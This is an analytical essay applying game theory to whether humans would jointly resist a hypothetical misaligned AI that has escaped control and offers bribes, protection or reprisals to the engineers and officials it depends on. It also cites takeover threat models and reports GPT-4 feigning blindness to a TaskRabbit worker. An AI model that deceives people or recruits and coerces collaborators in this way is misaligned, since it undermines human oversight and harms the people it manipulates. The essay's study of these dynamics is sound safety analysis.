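# Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken as models of human resistance to a rising AI

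## The choice and the three games

The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken are models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In each model, two people decide separately whether to cooperate, and the reason they might not differs from model to model. Social scientists have used these models for decades to think about strikes, arms races and revolts. Writers on AI risk also apply them to a hypothetical case in which a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals humans do not want, gains power and people must decide whether to resist it together.

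Suppose that such a system has escaped its developer's control and looks likely to win. It still needs technicians to keep the power on in its data centres, officials to sign its permits, and police officers not to switch it off. So it offers them money, protection for their families, or a good position once the struggle is over. Anyone who opposes it loses at least a job, and far more if it wins and retaliates. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how the two sides depend on each other, in which the AI depends on some humans more than on others. If that is right, the AI would make its best offers to the people it needs most.

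The running example is two engineers who each control one of the two power lines into a data centre that the AI cannot survive without. If both cut their lines, the centre loses power and the AI is finished. If only one does, the other line keeps the centre running and the AI knows whom to punish. Both engineers have received an offer, and they cannot consult each other. Each can resist, which means opposing the AI together with others at some personal sacrifice, or defect, which means siding with it for personal reward or safety.

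All this assumes the AI needs something from humans, since otherwise it would have no reason to bribe an engineer. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, set aside what they call high-power systems, which could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from humans.

A person defects when she knowingly helps the AI in exchange for something, including her own safety. Someone who is tricked into helping has not defected. Salib and Goldstein recount an episode from the early safety testing of GPT-4, in which the model tried to hire a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out of websites. When the worker asked why it needed help, the model pretended to be blind. Better information would do more for a person in that position than any promise that others will stand firm. Bystanders who neither help nor oppose the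 AI fit a two-choice game badly, though their inaction still benefits an AI that only needs people to keep out of its way.

### Payoffs, dominant choices and equilibria

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one person, all things considered, including money, fear, conscience and the fate of her children. Each engineer has four possible outcomes, which game theorists label R (reward), T (temptation), P (punishment) and S (sucker). The numbers here are one example.

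| Her payoff | The other resists | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She resists** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **She defects** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the other engineer resists, she gets 5 by defecting and 3 by resisting. If the other defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by resisting. Defecting is therefore her dominant choice, meaning it is better for her whatever the other does. The other engineer faces the same numbers and reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have had 3 if both had resisted. Both defecting is also the only Nash equilibrium, the only combination of choices from which neither engineer gains by changing only their own.

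Two differences in payoff determine the result. T − R, usually called greed, is what she gains by defecting on someone who resists. P − S, usually called fear, is what she saves by defecting when the other also defects. With these numbers, greed is 2 and fear is 1. Changing the sign of either produces a different game with its own equilibria, leaving aside strategies that involve tossing a coin.

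| Game | Ordering of payoffs | Best reply to a resister | Best reply to a defector | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | defect | defect | both defect |
| Stag hunt | R > T and P > S, with R > P | resist | defect | both resist; both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | defect | resist | one resists and the other defects |
| Deadlock | P > R, with T > R and P > S | defect | defect | both defect |

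### Where the games come from

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each freedom for testifying against the other; if both confess, both do worse than if both had kept quiet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker made up the story to explain a game of Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher's to an audience of psychologists. The same entry points out that each player needs to know only his own payoffs, because his best choice does not depend on what he expects the other to do. For the engineers to face a prisoner's dilemma, each must prefer a large reward under the AI's rule to ordinary freedom, and ordinary freedom to the smaller reward on offer if both sell out. Those are fairly unusual preferences when there are only two engineers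 and both are indispensable.

The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* of 1755, where hunters must all keep to their posts to catch a deer. In the passage quoted in the John Templeton Foundation's *All the World's a Stag*, a hunter who left to chase a passing hare "would have cared very little" about his companions' loss. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives a hunter a payoff of 4 for a deer caught together, 3 for a hare, and 0 for waiting for a deer alone. Neither hunter gains by exploiting the other, so one who is sure of his partner hunts deer, and one who isn't takes the hare. The engineers are in a stag hunt if no reward would make up for living under the AI, so that R is above T, but each would still rather be a paid collaborator than a lone saboteur.

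Definitions of the stag hunt differ on whether T equals P or exceeds it. In Skyrms's version a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, so the two are equal. He also allows a variant, under the same name, in which the hare hunter does a little better when the other goes for deer, since there is less competition for hares. *Social Dilemmas* uses the variant as its definition. The difference doesn't change the table of best replies, because the other person's choice determines whether T or P is available, so nobody chooses between them. It does affect how much a promise to resist can be trusted. If T exceeds P, even someone who intends to defect is better off if the other resists, so she has a reason to say "I'm with you" whether or not she means it, whereas if T equals P she gains nothing by lying.

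In chicken, two drivers race straight at each other, and the first to swerve loses face. If neither swerves, both die, so each wants to be the one who holds course but would rather swerve than crash. *Social Dilemmas* gives the example of a busy parent who would most like somebody else to bring the refreshments to a school party. Her second choice is to share the work, her third is to do it all herself, and her last is to have no party. If the data centre were rewired so that cutting either line was enough to stop the AI, the engineers might be in the parent's position. Each would like the other to take the risk, but would take it alone if she were sure that the other would not.

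In deadlock, people prefer everyone defecting to everyone resisting, and they get what they prefer. The game has no famous story, perhaps because it contains no dilemma. An engineer who would welcome the AI's rule is in this position. Less obviously, so is an engineer who hates the idea but thinks the AI would win even with both lines down, because joint resistance would then only get her punished.

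Which game people are in can also depend on how long they expect to keep dealing with one another. Skyrms starts from a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and supposes that after each round there is a 60% chance of another. He compares two policies: always defect, or cooperate until the other player defects and then always defect. Two people who both follow the second policy get an expected total of 7.5 each, while someone who always defects against such a partner gets 7, so R is now greater than T. A player who follows the second policy against a constant defector gets 4, against 5 for always defecting, so P is still greater than S and the repeated game is a stag hunt. With these payoffs, the change happens only if the chance of another round is above one half. People who resist an occupier or a dictator often have years of such rounds ahead of them. A takeover by an AI might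 be over in one round, in which case repetition could not turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

### Humanity against the AI, and humans among themselves

Much of the writing that applies these games to AI is about a different contest, between humanity and the AI. In Salib and Goldstein's model of this contest, each side can attack, meaning that it tries to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Mutual peace is worth 3,000 to each side and mutual attack 1,000, while a side that attacks a passive opponent gets 5,000 and leaves it with 0. These are the engineers' payoffs in thousands, and they again produce a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein say the exact figures do not matter. They derive the ordering of the payoffs from present law, which treats an AI as its owner's property. The owner therefore has a strong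 incentive to switch off or reprogram a misaligned system, and the system has a strong incentive to attack first.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, describes the same contest as a kind of assurance game, another name for the stag hunt. In his model, humans either trust an artificial general intelligence (AGI) or pre-empt it, and the AGI either cooperates or fights. Peace is an equilibrium only if the AGI would lose by fighting, and that condition is hard to meet. An AGI that values each time step 1% less than the one before, and runs a 1% risk of shutdown at every step, gains from a takeover unless it loses more than about 49 steps' worth of reward in the fight. The model also assumes that takeovers always succeed, which favours fighting. Saklakov disagrees with Salib and Goldstein less than the labels suggest, since neither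 paper has a peaceful equilibrium when the AGI would gain by fighting. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also discusses the assurance game for humans and AI, with the caveat that a game of one turn each is too simple for the relationship. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, prefers a bargaining model, in which two parties divide a pot of resources or fight over it.

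The game among humans is separate from the game between humans and the AI. Cutting the power is the cooperative move between the two engineers, but in Salib and Goldstein's matrix it counts as an attack, which is the uncooperative move. Advice to "cooperate" in one game therefore recommends the opposite action in the other.

The two games are connected by the assumption that humanity can act as one player. Salib and Goldstein adopt it openly, following older models of war that treat a state as a single decision-maker. To support it, they argue that by default lawyers, judges, police and even soldiers will enforce the law, and individuals who deviate will face consequences. A misaligned AI would make its offers to these same people. If enough of them accept, humanity can no longer make the move that the model calls "attack", whatever its payoff.

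The closest existing model of the human side comes from Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*. Their subject is job loss, with no AI handing out rewards. A movement that wants to restrict the replacement of workers faces a stronger movement that wants none of those restrictions, and its members vote on whether to unite. Uniting costs each member a one-off amount c. If the movement wins, each member gets a benefit b in every later period, discounted at a rate r. With q for the probability of winning, a member votes against unity when

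$$\frac{1}{e^{r}-1}\cdot\frac{b}{c}\cdot\bigl(q_{\text{united}}-q_{\text{divided}}\bigr)<1.$$

In the simplest version of the model, against an opponent ten times as strong and split into ten parts, a movement in two halves wins with a probability of about 0.07%, and a united one with about 9%. At a discount rate of 5% per period, a member supports unity if the benefit per period, b, is more than roughly 57% of the one-off cost. The formula also precisely defines the two kinds of reluctant member that lead to deadlock. For the "collaborationist", b is negative because he expects to do better if the other side wins. The defeatist thinks the opponent is so strong that both probabilities are near zero.

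The model leaves out the danger of resisting alone. Unity requires a unanimous vote, and if anyone vetoes it, nobody bears its cost. A member who votes for unity and is blocked ends up no worse off than the member who blocked it, so T, P and S are all equal. Greed is negative and fear is zero, so a member who prefers unity can vote for it without worrying about how the others will vote. An AI that punishes a lone saboteur pushes S below P, and one that rewards its collaborators raises T. Both changes make the engineers' problem harder than the one Park and Tegmark solved.

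Which of the three games applies depends on whether each person whose help the AI wants would rather resist with the others or defect while they resist. The general idea of a takeover can't settle this, because the AI sets some of the payoffs. If she would rather resist, the game is a stag hunt. She will resist once she expects the others to, so reassurance may be enough, since it changes what people expect of one another without changing the payoffs. If she would rather defect, the game is a prisoner's dilemma or chicken. In a prisoner's dilemma, learning that the others are standing firm won't change her choice, and in chicken it gives her a reason to leave the risk to them. Someone then has to change her payoffs through enforcement or settle whose turn it is to take the risk.

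## Writing down the payoffs

An engineer deciding whether to cut her power line cares who wins, but her choice also depends on how much cutting it would change the odds. The model uses six quantities. A human victory is worth V to her, and resisting lowers her payoff by c whichever side wins. If the AI wins, it gives each defector a reward worth b. Humans win with probability w₀ if neither engineer resists, w₁ if one does and w₂ if both do. For simplicity, V, c and b are the same for both engineers.

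These values need a common scale because the model multiplies some of them by probabilities. Suppose life under the AI, with no reward or punishment, is worth 0 and a human victory is worth 100. Then b = 20 means she is indifferent between life as a rewarded collaborator and a gamble with a 20% chance of human victory and an 80% chance of unrewarded life under the AI. This value already allows for any shame she would feel and any doubt that the AI will deliver the reward. If c = 10, she would be willing to resist if doing so raised the chance of victory by ten percentage points and no one offered her a reward for collaborating.

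Her payoffs are expected values, which weight each possible result by its probability. If both engineers resist, humans win with probability w₂ and she loses c whether or not they win, so R = w₂V − c. If she resists alone, the probability falls to w₁ and she still loses c, so S = w₁V − c. If she defects while the other engineer resists, she doesn't lose c, and she benefits from a human victory with probability w₁ and gets the AI's reward otherwise. If both defect, the same holds with w₀ in place of w₁.

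$$R=w_2V-c \qquad\qquad T=w_1V+(1-w_1)b$$
$$S=w_1V-c \qquad\qquad P=w_0V+(1-w_0)b$$

### Greed, fear and what each resister adds

Subtracting one payoff from another gives greed and fear:

$$\text{greed}=T-R=c+(1-w_1)b-(w_2-w_1)V$$
$$\text{fear}=P-S=c+(1-w_0)b-(w_1-w_0)V$$

In both formulas, the first two terms are what she gains by defecting, namely the cost she avoids plus her expected reward. The last term is what she loses, which is V times the amount her resistance would have added to the chance of victory. So for given values of V, c and b, the game depends mainly on how much each further resister adds to that chance. If the first resister adds a lot and the second adds little, fear is negative and greed is positive. If the first adds little and the second adds a lot, the signs are reversed.

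Take V = 100, c = 10, b = 20 and w₀ = 0. An engineer who expects the other to defect will resist if that adds more than 30 percentage points to the chance of victory. An engineer who expects the other to resist needs to add only 30 − 20w₁ points, because the other's resistance has already made it less likely that the AI will be able to pay. Because of this lower threshold, even if both engineers add the same amount, the game is a stag hunt when that amount is between 25 and 30 points.

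*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses "greed" and "fear" strictly for differences between payoffs, not for feelings, and they should be read the same way here. An engineer with positive greed may want nothing from the AI. She may see that the other line is already down, so cutting hers would change little and she would lose her job for it.

The same work names a third difference, the value of exchange, which is R − P. Here it is the amount by which joint resistance beats joint defection:

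$$R-P=(w_2-w_0)V-c-(1-w_0)b$$

Players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma but not in deadlock, and a classification by greed and fear alone misses this difference. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sorts the social dilemmas by those two motives: greed alone gives chicken, fear alone gives the stag hunt, and both together give the prisoner's dilemma. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) make the same division in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, where they call the motives "tensions". They state that the division works only if everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When an AI may be too strong to beat, people may not have that preference.

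### Four strengths of AI

Every row of the table uses V = 100, c = 10, b = 20 and w₀ = 0. Only the chances of winning change, and they fall or stay the same from one row to the next.

| The AI | w₁ | w₂ | R | T | S | P | Greed | Fear | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One resister would probably stop it | 0.7 | 0.8 | 70 | 76 | 60 | 20 | 6 | −40 | Chicken |
| Two would probably stop it, one probably not | 0.2 | 0.8 | 70 | 36 | 10 | 20 | −34 | 10 | Stag hunt |
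| Two would have a fair chance | 0.2 | 0.4 | 30 | 36 | 10 | 20 | 6 | 10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Even two would probably fail | 0.05 | 0.2 | 10 | 24 | −5 | 20 | 14 | 25 | Deadlock |

In the chicken row, the data centre can barely run on one line. If an engineer expects the other to defect, resisting raises the chance of victory from 0 to 70%, which is worth far more to her than the 30 she gives up. If she expects the other to resist, resisting too adds only ten percentage points. That gain is worth 10, exactly the cost of resisting, so she does better to defect and keep a 30% chance of collecting the AI's reward. Each engineer would therefore prefer the other to be the one who resists.

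It is not obvious that both should resist in this row. Their combined payoff is 140 if both do and 136 if only one does. If w₂ were 0.77 instead of 0.8, the game would still be chicken, but the combined payoff would be 134 if both resisted and still 136 if only one did. Santos and colleagues exclude such cases from their dilemmas by requiring that 2R exceed T + S. There is no reason to exclude them for the engineers, and in such cases it may be best for only one person to take the risk.

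Suppose the AI now installs backup power that can usually make up for the loss of one line but not of two. A lone resister adds 20 points, too few to justify the 30 she gives up, while someone who joins another resister adds 60. The payoff from joint resistance is still 70, as it was in the chicken row, but the free rider's payoff has dropped from 76 to 36. Nobody wants to free ride on a resister any more, but each engineer now has a reason to worry about resisting alone.

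In the prisoner's dilemma row, each resister adds 20 points of chance whatever the other does. To gain those 20 points she gives up 30 if the other defects and 26 if the other resists, so she always does better by defecting. But her 20 points also help the other engineer, whose resistance helps her in the same way, so if both resist, each gains 40 points and gives up 30. The dilemma arises because each makes the whole sacrifice for her own contribution but gets only half of what it produces.

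By the last row, the two of them together add only 20 points. Each would give up 30 to gain 20, so both are better off taking the reward.

The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured anything like them for a real AI. But the label depends only on the order of the payoffs, so many other sets of numbers would give the same four games. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985), an essay on relations between states, makes this point about games played once. Still, a change in one estimate can be enough to reorder the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma row, lowering the cost of resisting from 10 to 3 makes R 37 and T 36, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Anyone whose argument depends on one of these labels should therefore state how far the estimates would have to move to change it.

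In a fifth case, neither greed nor fear is positive. With w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.8, the payoffs are R = 70, T = 52, S = 30 and P = 20, so each engineer does better by resisting, whatever the other does. Heckathorn (1996), in *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action*, calls this the privileged game, and Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, call it by-product mutualism. An engineer who defects while the other resists gets 52 to the other's 30, but she would get 70 by resisting too. Human resistance to an AI could turn out to be this easy, and a model that contains only dilemmas would exclude this case.

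### Which kinds of resistance add up

Biologists have studied the same structure in organisms that produce something others can use. Hauert and colleagues suppose that the first cooperator in a group creates a benefit that everyone shares, and that each further cooperator's contribution is worth a fixed multiple of the one before. If the multiple is below 1, which they call discounting, each contribution adds less than the last. They give the example of foraging yeast, where the first cell to produce an enzyme may save the group from starving, while later producers add food the group doesn't need. A multiple above 1, which they call synergy, makes each contribution worth more than the last, as can happen when a chemical reaction speeds up more than proportionally with enzyme concentration.

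With two people, g is each one's share of the first contribution, and s is the second contribution's value as a multiple of the first's. A lone cooperator gets g − c, the defector beside her gets g, two cooperators get g + sg − c each, and two defectors get nothing. Greed is then c − sg and fear is c − g. The game is chicken if sg < c < g and a stag hunt if g < c < sg. This is the engineers' model with the bribe removed and w₀ set to 0, where s is the second resister's addition divided by the first's. In the table, s is 0.14 in the chicken row, 1 in the prisoner's dilemma row, and 3 in both the stag hunt and deadlock rows. Two engineers who work well together are still in deadlock if the stakes they can affect are too small.

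Sabotage, strikes and refusals to work probably differ in how much each additional resister adds. If the AI has one vulnerable component that several people can reach, each additional resister adds much less than the one before (steeply discounted returns). If it has a spare for everything, only simultaneous failures will hurt it, and each additional resister adds more than the one before (synergistic returns).

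*Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision* (Hovi, 1986) looks at the extremes in how many people must cooperate to provide a public good. Hovi follows the economist Mancur Olson in defining a public good as one that nobody in the group can feasibly be kept from enjoying. Some public goods are "lumpy", meaning they come whole or not at all. In one of his examples, several people stand on a dock while someone is drowning. One rescuer is enough, and a second adds nothing. In another, neighbours want quiet on a Sunday morning, which requires all of them to cooperate.

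With the engineers' values, the dock corresponds to w₁ = w₂ = 1. A free rider gets 100, a resister gets 90 whether or not the other person resists, and each gets 20 if nobody resists. That is chicken with a tie between R and S. The quiet Sunday corresponds to w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, as does the engineers' original situation, in which the centre fails only if both lines go down. This gives R = 90, T = P = 20 and S = −10, a stag hunt in Skyrms's strict version. No choice of V, b and c can produce a prisoner's dilemma here, because that requires T > R > P, and T and P both equal b. To get one, the AI would have to reward a lone defector more than each of two, which means a larger b in T than in P. It might well do so, since a lone defector has saved it from defeat.

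### What changes as the AI grows stronger

The table runs from chicken to deadlock by way of the other two games, but the order can vary because an AI can become harder to beat in different ways. Suppose both chances in the chicken row shrink by the same proportion. At 40% of their original size, w₁ is 0.28 and w₂ is 0.32, and the payoffs are R = 22, T = 42.4, S = 18 and P = 20. The engineers have then gone from chicken to a prisoner's dilemma without passing through a stag hunt. At 30% they are in deadlock.

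The game becomes a stag hunt when the AI's growth hurts lone resisters more than united ones. Redundant equipment has this effect, as does surveillance that lets the AI deal quickly with one saboteur but not several at once. Heckathorn describes the general effect using a production function, which relates how much people contribute to how much of the shared good they get. When the function accelerates more sharply, partial cooperation yields less, and T and S both fall. Once T is below R, a prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. In the engineers' prisoner's dilemma, this happens when w₁ drops below 0.125 while w₂ stays at 0.4. At w₁ = 0.1, T is 28 and R is still 30.

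Strangely, joint resistance has become easier to sustain even though the AI is stronger. Free riding depended on the other engineer having a reasonable chance alone, and that chance is now poor. But S has also fallen from 10 to 0, so a resister whose partner lets her down is worse off than before. Anyone trying to keep the two together would face less greed (the temptation to free ride) and more fear (of being left to resist alone).

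Economists call two people's resistance a strategic complement if each becomes more willing to resist when the other does, and a strategic substitute if each becomes less willing. In this model it is a complement whenever fear exceeds greed, which is true in every row of the table except chicken. In the prisoner's dilemma row, an engineer gains 10 by defecting if the other defects and 6 if the other resists, so she defects either way. Colleagues' resistance can therefore make someone more willing to resist without making the game a stag hunt, and she may still sell out.

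The AI's growth would probably also increase the bribe b, since a richer AI has more to give. Without a bribe (b = 0), each engineer in the stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma rows resists whatever the other does. The deadlock row becomes a stag hunt, with R = 10, T = 5, P = 0 and S = −5. In the chicken row, an engineer whose partner resists is indifferent between resisting and not resisting.

Now let the bribe grow, with w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.8:

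| Reward b | Game |
|---|---|
| Below 10 | No dilemma: each resists whatever the other does |
| 10 to 62.5 | Stag hunt |
| 62.5 to 70 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 70 | Deadlock |

Only a narrow range of bribes produces a prisoner's dilemma here. For most of the range, the AI's money works by making each engineer afraid that the other will take it, and a bribe large enough to make her betray a loyal partner is almost large enough to make her prefer the AI's victory. With w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4, a much wider range of bribes, from b = 12.5 to b = 30, produces a prisoner's dilemma. If the AI paid in advance and defectors kept the money whoever won, b would count in full in both T and P, and all four rows of the original table would keep their labels.

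Reprisals, unlike rewards, lower the payoffs to resisting. Suppose that an AI that wins also inflicts a modest loss of 20 on anyone who resisted it. Because resisters bear this loss only when humans lose, it adds 20(1 − w₂) to greed and 20(1 − w₁) to fear, and fear rises more. In the stag hunt row, fear goes from 10 to 26 and greed from −34 to −30, so the game is still a stag hunt, but resisting is much riskier. In the prisoner's dilemma row, R drops from 30 to 18, below the 20 that each gets if both defect, and the game becomes deadlock, in which the two no longer have a common interest in resisting.

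Games can also change in the friendlier direction. In *Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game*, Király, Varga and Garay build a toy model of animals that hunt in pairs, where the payoffs depend on a physical trait that evolves along with behaviour. The pair's game can move from a prisoner's dilemma through hawk–dove, another name for chicken, to one in which cooperation is simply the better choice. The change comes from natural selection, which is not a model of engineers in a crisis, but the dependence of payoffs on circumstances carries over. People, like the AI, can change the game, by making two resisters more effective or by reducing what people lose by resisting.

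### Where the diagnosis goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to name the game first and then choose payoffs to fit it. Bribes and betrayal don't necessarily make a situation a prisoner's dilemma, though cooperation problems have a reputation for being one. Hovi wrote his paper partly to show that not all problems of providing public goods have that form. In the table, people with identical values who receive identical offers play four different games, so people can't tell which game they are in just from having a tempting offer.

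Behaviour is not a reliable guide either. If both engineers take the AI's reward, the game may have been a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt in which neither trusted the other, or deadlock. Oye, following a warning by the political scientist Harrison Wagner, advises analysts who observe conflict to consider deadlock before asking why a common interest went unrealised. The advice is good, but if the AI punishes resisters, frightened people and willing collaborators would look much the same from outside. To tell them apart, one would need to know what each engineer would have done if she had been sure the other would resist.

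Another mistake is to give the defector only the AI's reward, so that T = (1 − w₁)b, and forget that free riders share in a human victory. In the chicken row this makes T equal to 6 instead of 76, and both engineers appear certain to resist. In the prisoner's dilemma row T becomes 16 instead of 36, and the game looks like a stag hunt, for which reassurance would seem to be enough. The missing term is w₁V, so the error is largest where a lone resister has the best chance. Hauert and colleagues illustrate chicken with two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift. If one shovels, the other gets home too without leaving the car. Likewise, if a lone resister won, the engineer who sold out would also be free, unless the winners found a way to punish collaborators.

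The opposite error is to treat a hopeless fight, or deadlock, as a prisoner's dilemma. The two games have the same best replies and equilibrium. But if an outside force makes both engineers resist, each one's payoff rises from 20 to 30 in the prisoner's dilemma row and falls from 20 to 10 in the deadlock row.

Published classifications make the confusion easy. Hauert and colleagues first say that a social dilemma requires R to exceed P, but they later identify the prisoner's dilemma only by a cost too high for anyone to cooperate, whatever the others do. In the two-person version, a cost above g + sg also meets that condition, and then even full cooperation isn't worth it. The scale that Santos and colleagues use can mislead in a similar way. It sets R to 1 and P to 0 by subtracting P from every payoff and dividing by R − P. In the deadlock row, R − P is −10, and dividing by a negative number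 reverses the order of the payoffs. T becomes −0.4 and S becomes 2.5, which falls in the region of their map where cooperation wins easily. They rule this out by assuming that R exceeds P, but anyone who uses the scale without that assumption will mistake the most hopeless case for the easiest.

Heckathorn calls a game with the deadlock ordering of payoffs the altruist's dilemma, because people who act for each other's sake end up worse off than selfish ones. His example is his own extended family, whose senior members decided that the adults were spending too much on presents for one another. In the deadlock row, an engineer who cared only about her colleague would resist, since her resistance benefits the colleague whatever the colleague does. If both were that generous, each would get 10 instead of 20.

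With the other values in the table, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when w₂, the chance of winning together, is above 0.3 and deadlock when it is below. Two engineers who agree on the value of freedom, the losses from resisting and the AI's offer can therefore disagree about whether to resist at all, if one puts that chance at 35% and the other at 25%.

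## Finding out whether people prefer joint resistance

Suppose an engineer learns that her colleague is about to cut the other power line. If she would then cut her own, she prefers R to T, and greed is negative. If she would take the AI's reward instead, she prefers T to R, and greed is positive. The sign depends on how much she values victory, what she would lose by resisting, the AI's reward and the chances of winning. Nobody can look these values up, because they depend on what she expects from the AI and from other people, and on how much she cares about others.

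### Whether the AI would keep its promise

The reward b already allows for her doubts about payment. To see how much those doubts matter, suppose the AI promises her a position worth 60, on the scale where unrewarded life under the AI is 0 and a human victory is 100. She thinks the AI will pay with probability k and will otherwise kill her, which she values at −60. Then

$$b = 60k - 60(1-k) = 120k - 60.$$

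The prisoner's dilemma row of the earlier table gives chances of 20% for one resister and 40% for two. With those chances, an engineer resists whatever her colleague does if k is below about 58%. Between 58% and 60% the game is a stag hunt, between 60% and 75% it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 75% it is deadlock. An engineer who thinks the AI is as likely to kill her as to pay her is in the first range, so she resists regardless.

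While the AI is still recruiting, it has a reason to pay its helpers, because cheating one would warn others. That reason disappears once it has won, and then a lot depends on whether it still needs them. Some writers doubt that an AI strong enough to take control would ever be better off keeping humans around, since very few goals require human bodies. Others reply that today's systems can do nothing without people, and that nobody has explained how an AI would end this dependence. *Comparative Advantage and AI*, an online discussion, includes a similar dispute. One side argues that trade usually fails because the parties can't coordinate, whatever their relative power, and that people would trade with mosquitoes if mosquitoes could make agreements. The other side replies that people are close to being able to kill every mosquito, and might do it even if a bargain were possible. An AI could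 pay in advance so that its helpers didn't have to trust it to pay later, but the money would be no use to them if it then killed them.

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that if superhuman AI is built, humans will by default lose control of it. *Book Review*, whose author would add a "probably" to the book's title, stresses that the two mean "everyone dies" literally, which would include people who helped the AI.

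For someone who believes this, the AI's reward lasts only until it discards her. If that is a few months away, b is close to zero, and the engineers in the prisoner's dilemma row would both resist. But a seventy-year-old engineer who expects the AI to need her for another fifteen years loses little if it discards her after that, unless she cares about the people who would outlive her. Even with b at zero, an engineer might leave the danger of resisting to somebody else. If one resister has a 70% chance of success and two have 75%, R is 65 and T is 70, so the game is still chicken, although defeat would kill them both.

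Most people who worry about extinction put the chance well below certainty. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. An engineer weighing a bribe needs to know the chance that everyone dies *if* the AI wins, which must be higher than the overall chance. Someone who puts the chance of an AI victory at 20% and the chance of extinction at 10%, and thinks an AI could kill everyone only by winning, believes that half of all AI victories would kill the helpers too. With the numbers above, that is enough to make the bribe worthless.

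The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), agrees that the risk of extinction is significant but does not think it is near certain. He thinks people might be able to design a superintelligent AI that is humble and cautious. He also suggests that such an AI might preserve much of what is valuable in humanity and count as "our worthy descendants". That idea would make some people less keen to resist it. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also regards it as an open question whether AI would cause extinction.

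### What a human victory would mean for a defector

If one person resists alone and wins, a colleague who defected also goes free unless the winners punish her. Suppose they impose a loss worth F on anyone who helped the AI. Her expected payoff from defecting on a resister then falls by w₁F, where w₁ is a lone resister's chance of winning. In the prisoner's dilemma row, R exceeds T once F is above 30, and the game becomes a stag hunt. In the chicken row, where w₁ is 70%, an F above about 9 is enough to make her resist whatever her colleague does. Punishment after a human victory deters least when that victory is unlikely, which is also when the AI's offer is most tempting.

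She may also think she is unlikely to be caught. If she puts the chance at one in four, the penalty needed to deter her rises from 30 to 120. That is more than victory is worth to her, so the winners would have to leave her worse off than an ordinary person living under the AI.

F doesn't require a law. The winners can't easily deny her benefits that everyone around her enjoys, such as survival or the end of the AI's surveillance. But employers can refuse to hire her, and her friends can stop speaking to her. An AI that kept its payments secret would remove most of her fear of such treatment.

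### Payoffs in money and payoffs all things considered

A table of salaries and prison terms would leave out loyalty and conscience. The economist Amartya Sen used this gap to argue that people whose material payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma may not be in one. Sen (1967), *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, is about how much a society should save. Hammond (2008), *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, summarises the two games Sen introduced. The "isolation paradox" is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In the "assurance problem", cooperating is the best choice if everyone else cooperates, and only then.

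Macintosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes a further step by Sen, who treats the games as different rankings of the same four outcomes.

| Sen's ranking | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T | R | P | S |
| Assurance game | R | T | P | S |
| Other-regarding | R | S | T | P |

The prison sentences are identical in all three rows. Someone who cares only about his own sentence has the first ranking, and Sen suggested that a moral person would have one of the other two. The first two rankings differ only in the order of R and T. A game with the money payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma can therefore be an assurance game for people who would rather stand by a partner than profit by betraying him. A person with the third ranking cooperates whatever the other does.

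Sen's argument needs one refinement to fit the engineers, because loyalty can make them care about different outcomes. The first row of the table below repeats the earlier prisoner's dilemma, taking its payoffs to count only what happens to the engineer herself. Each of the other rows adds one concern to the first.

| What else she cares about | R | T | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 36 | 10 | 20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
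| Loyalty: betraying someone who resists costs her 8 | 30 | 28 | 10 | 20 | Stag hunt |
| Conscience: helping the AI costs her 12 in any case | 30 | 24 | 10 | 8 | No dilemma: she resists |
| Pride: resisting when nobody else does is worth 12 | 30 | 36 | 22 | 20 | Chicken |
| The species: a human victory is worth 140, not 100 | 46 | 44 | 18 | 20 | Stag hunt |

A desire for revenge can change her payoffs in several ways. If she wants the AI beaten, V is larger. If she finds fighting it satisfying in itself, c is smaller. If she can't bear a colleague selling out while she suffers, S is lower and she becomes more afraid to resist alone.

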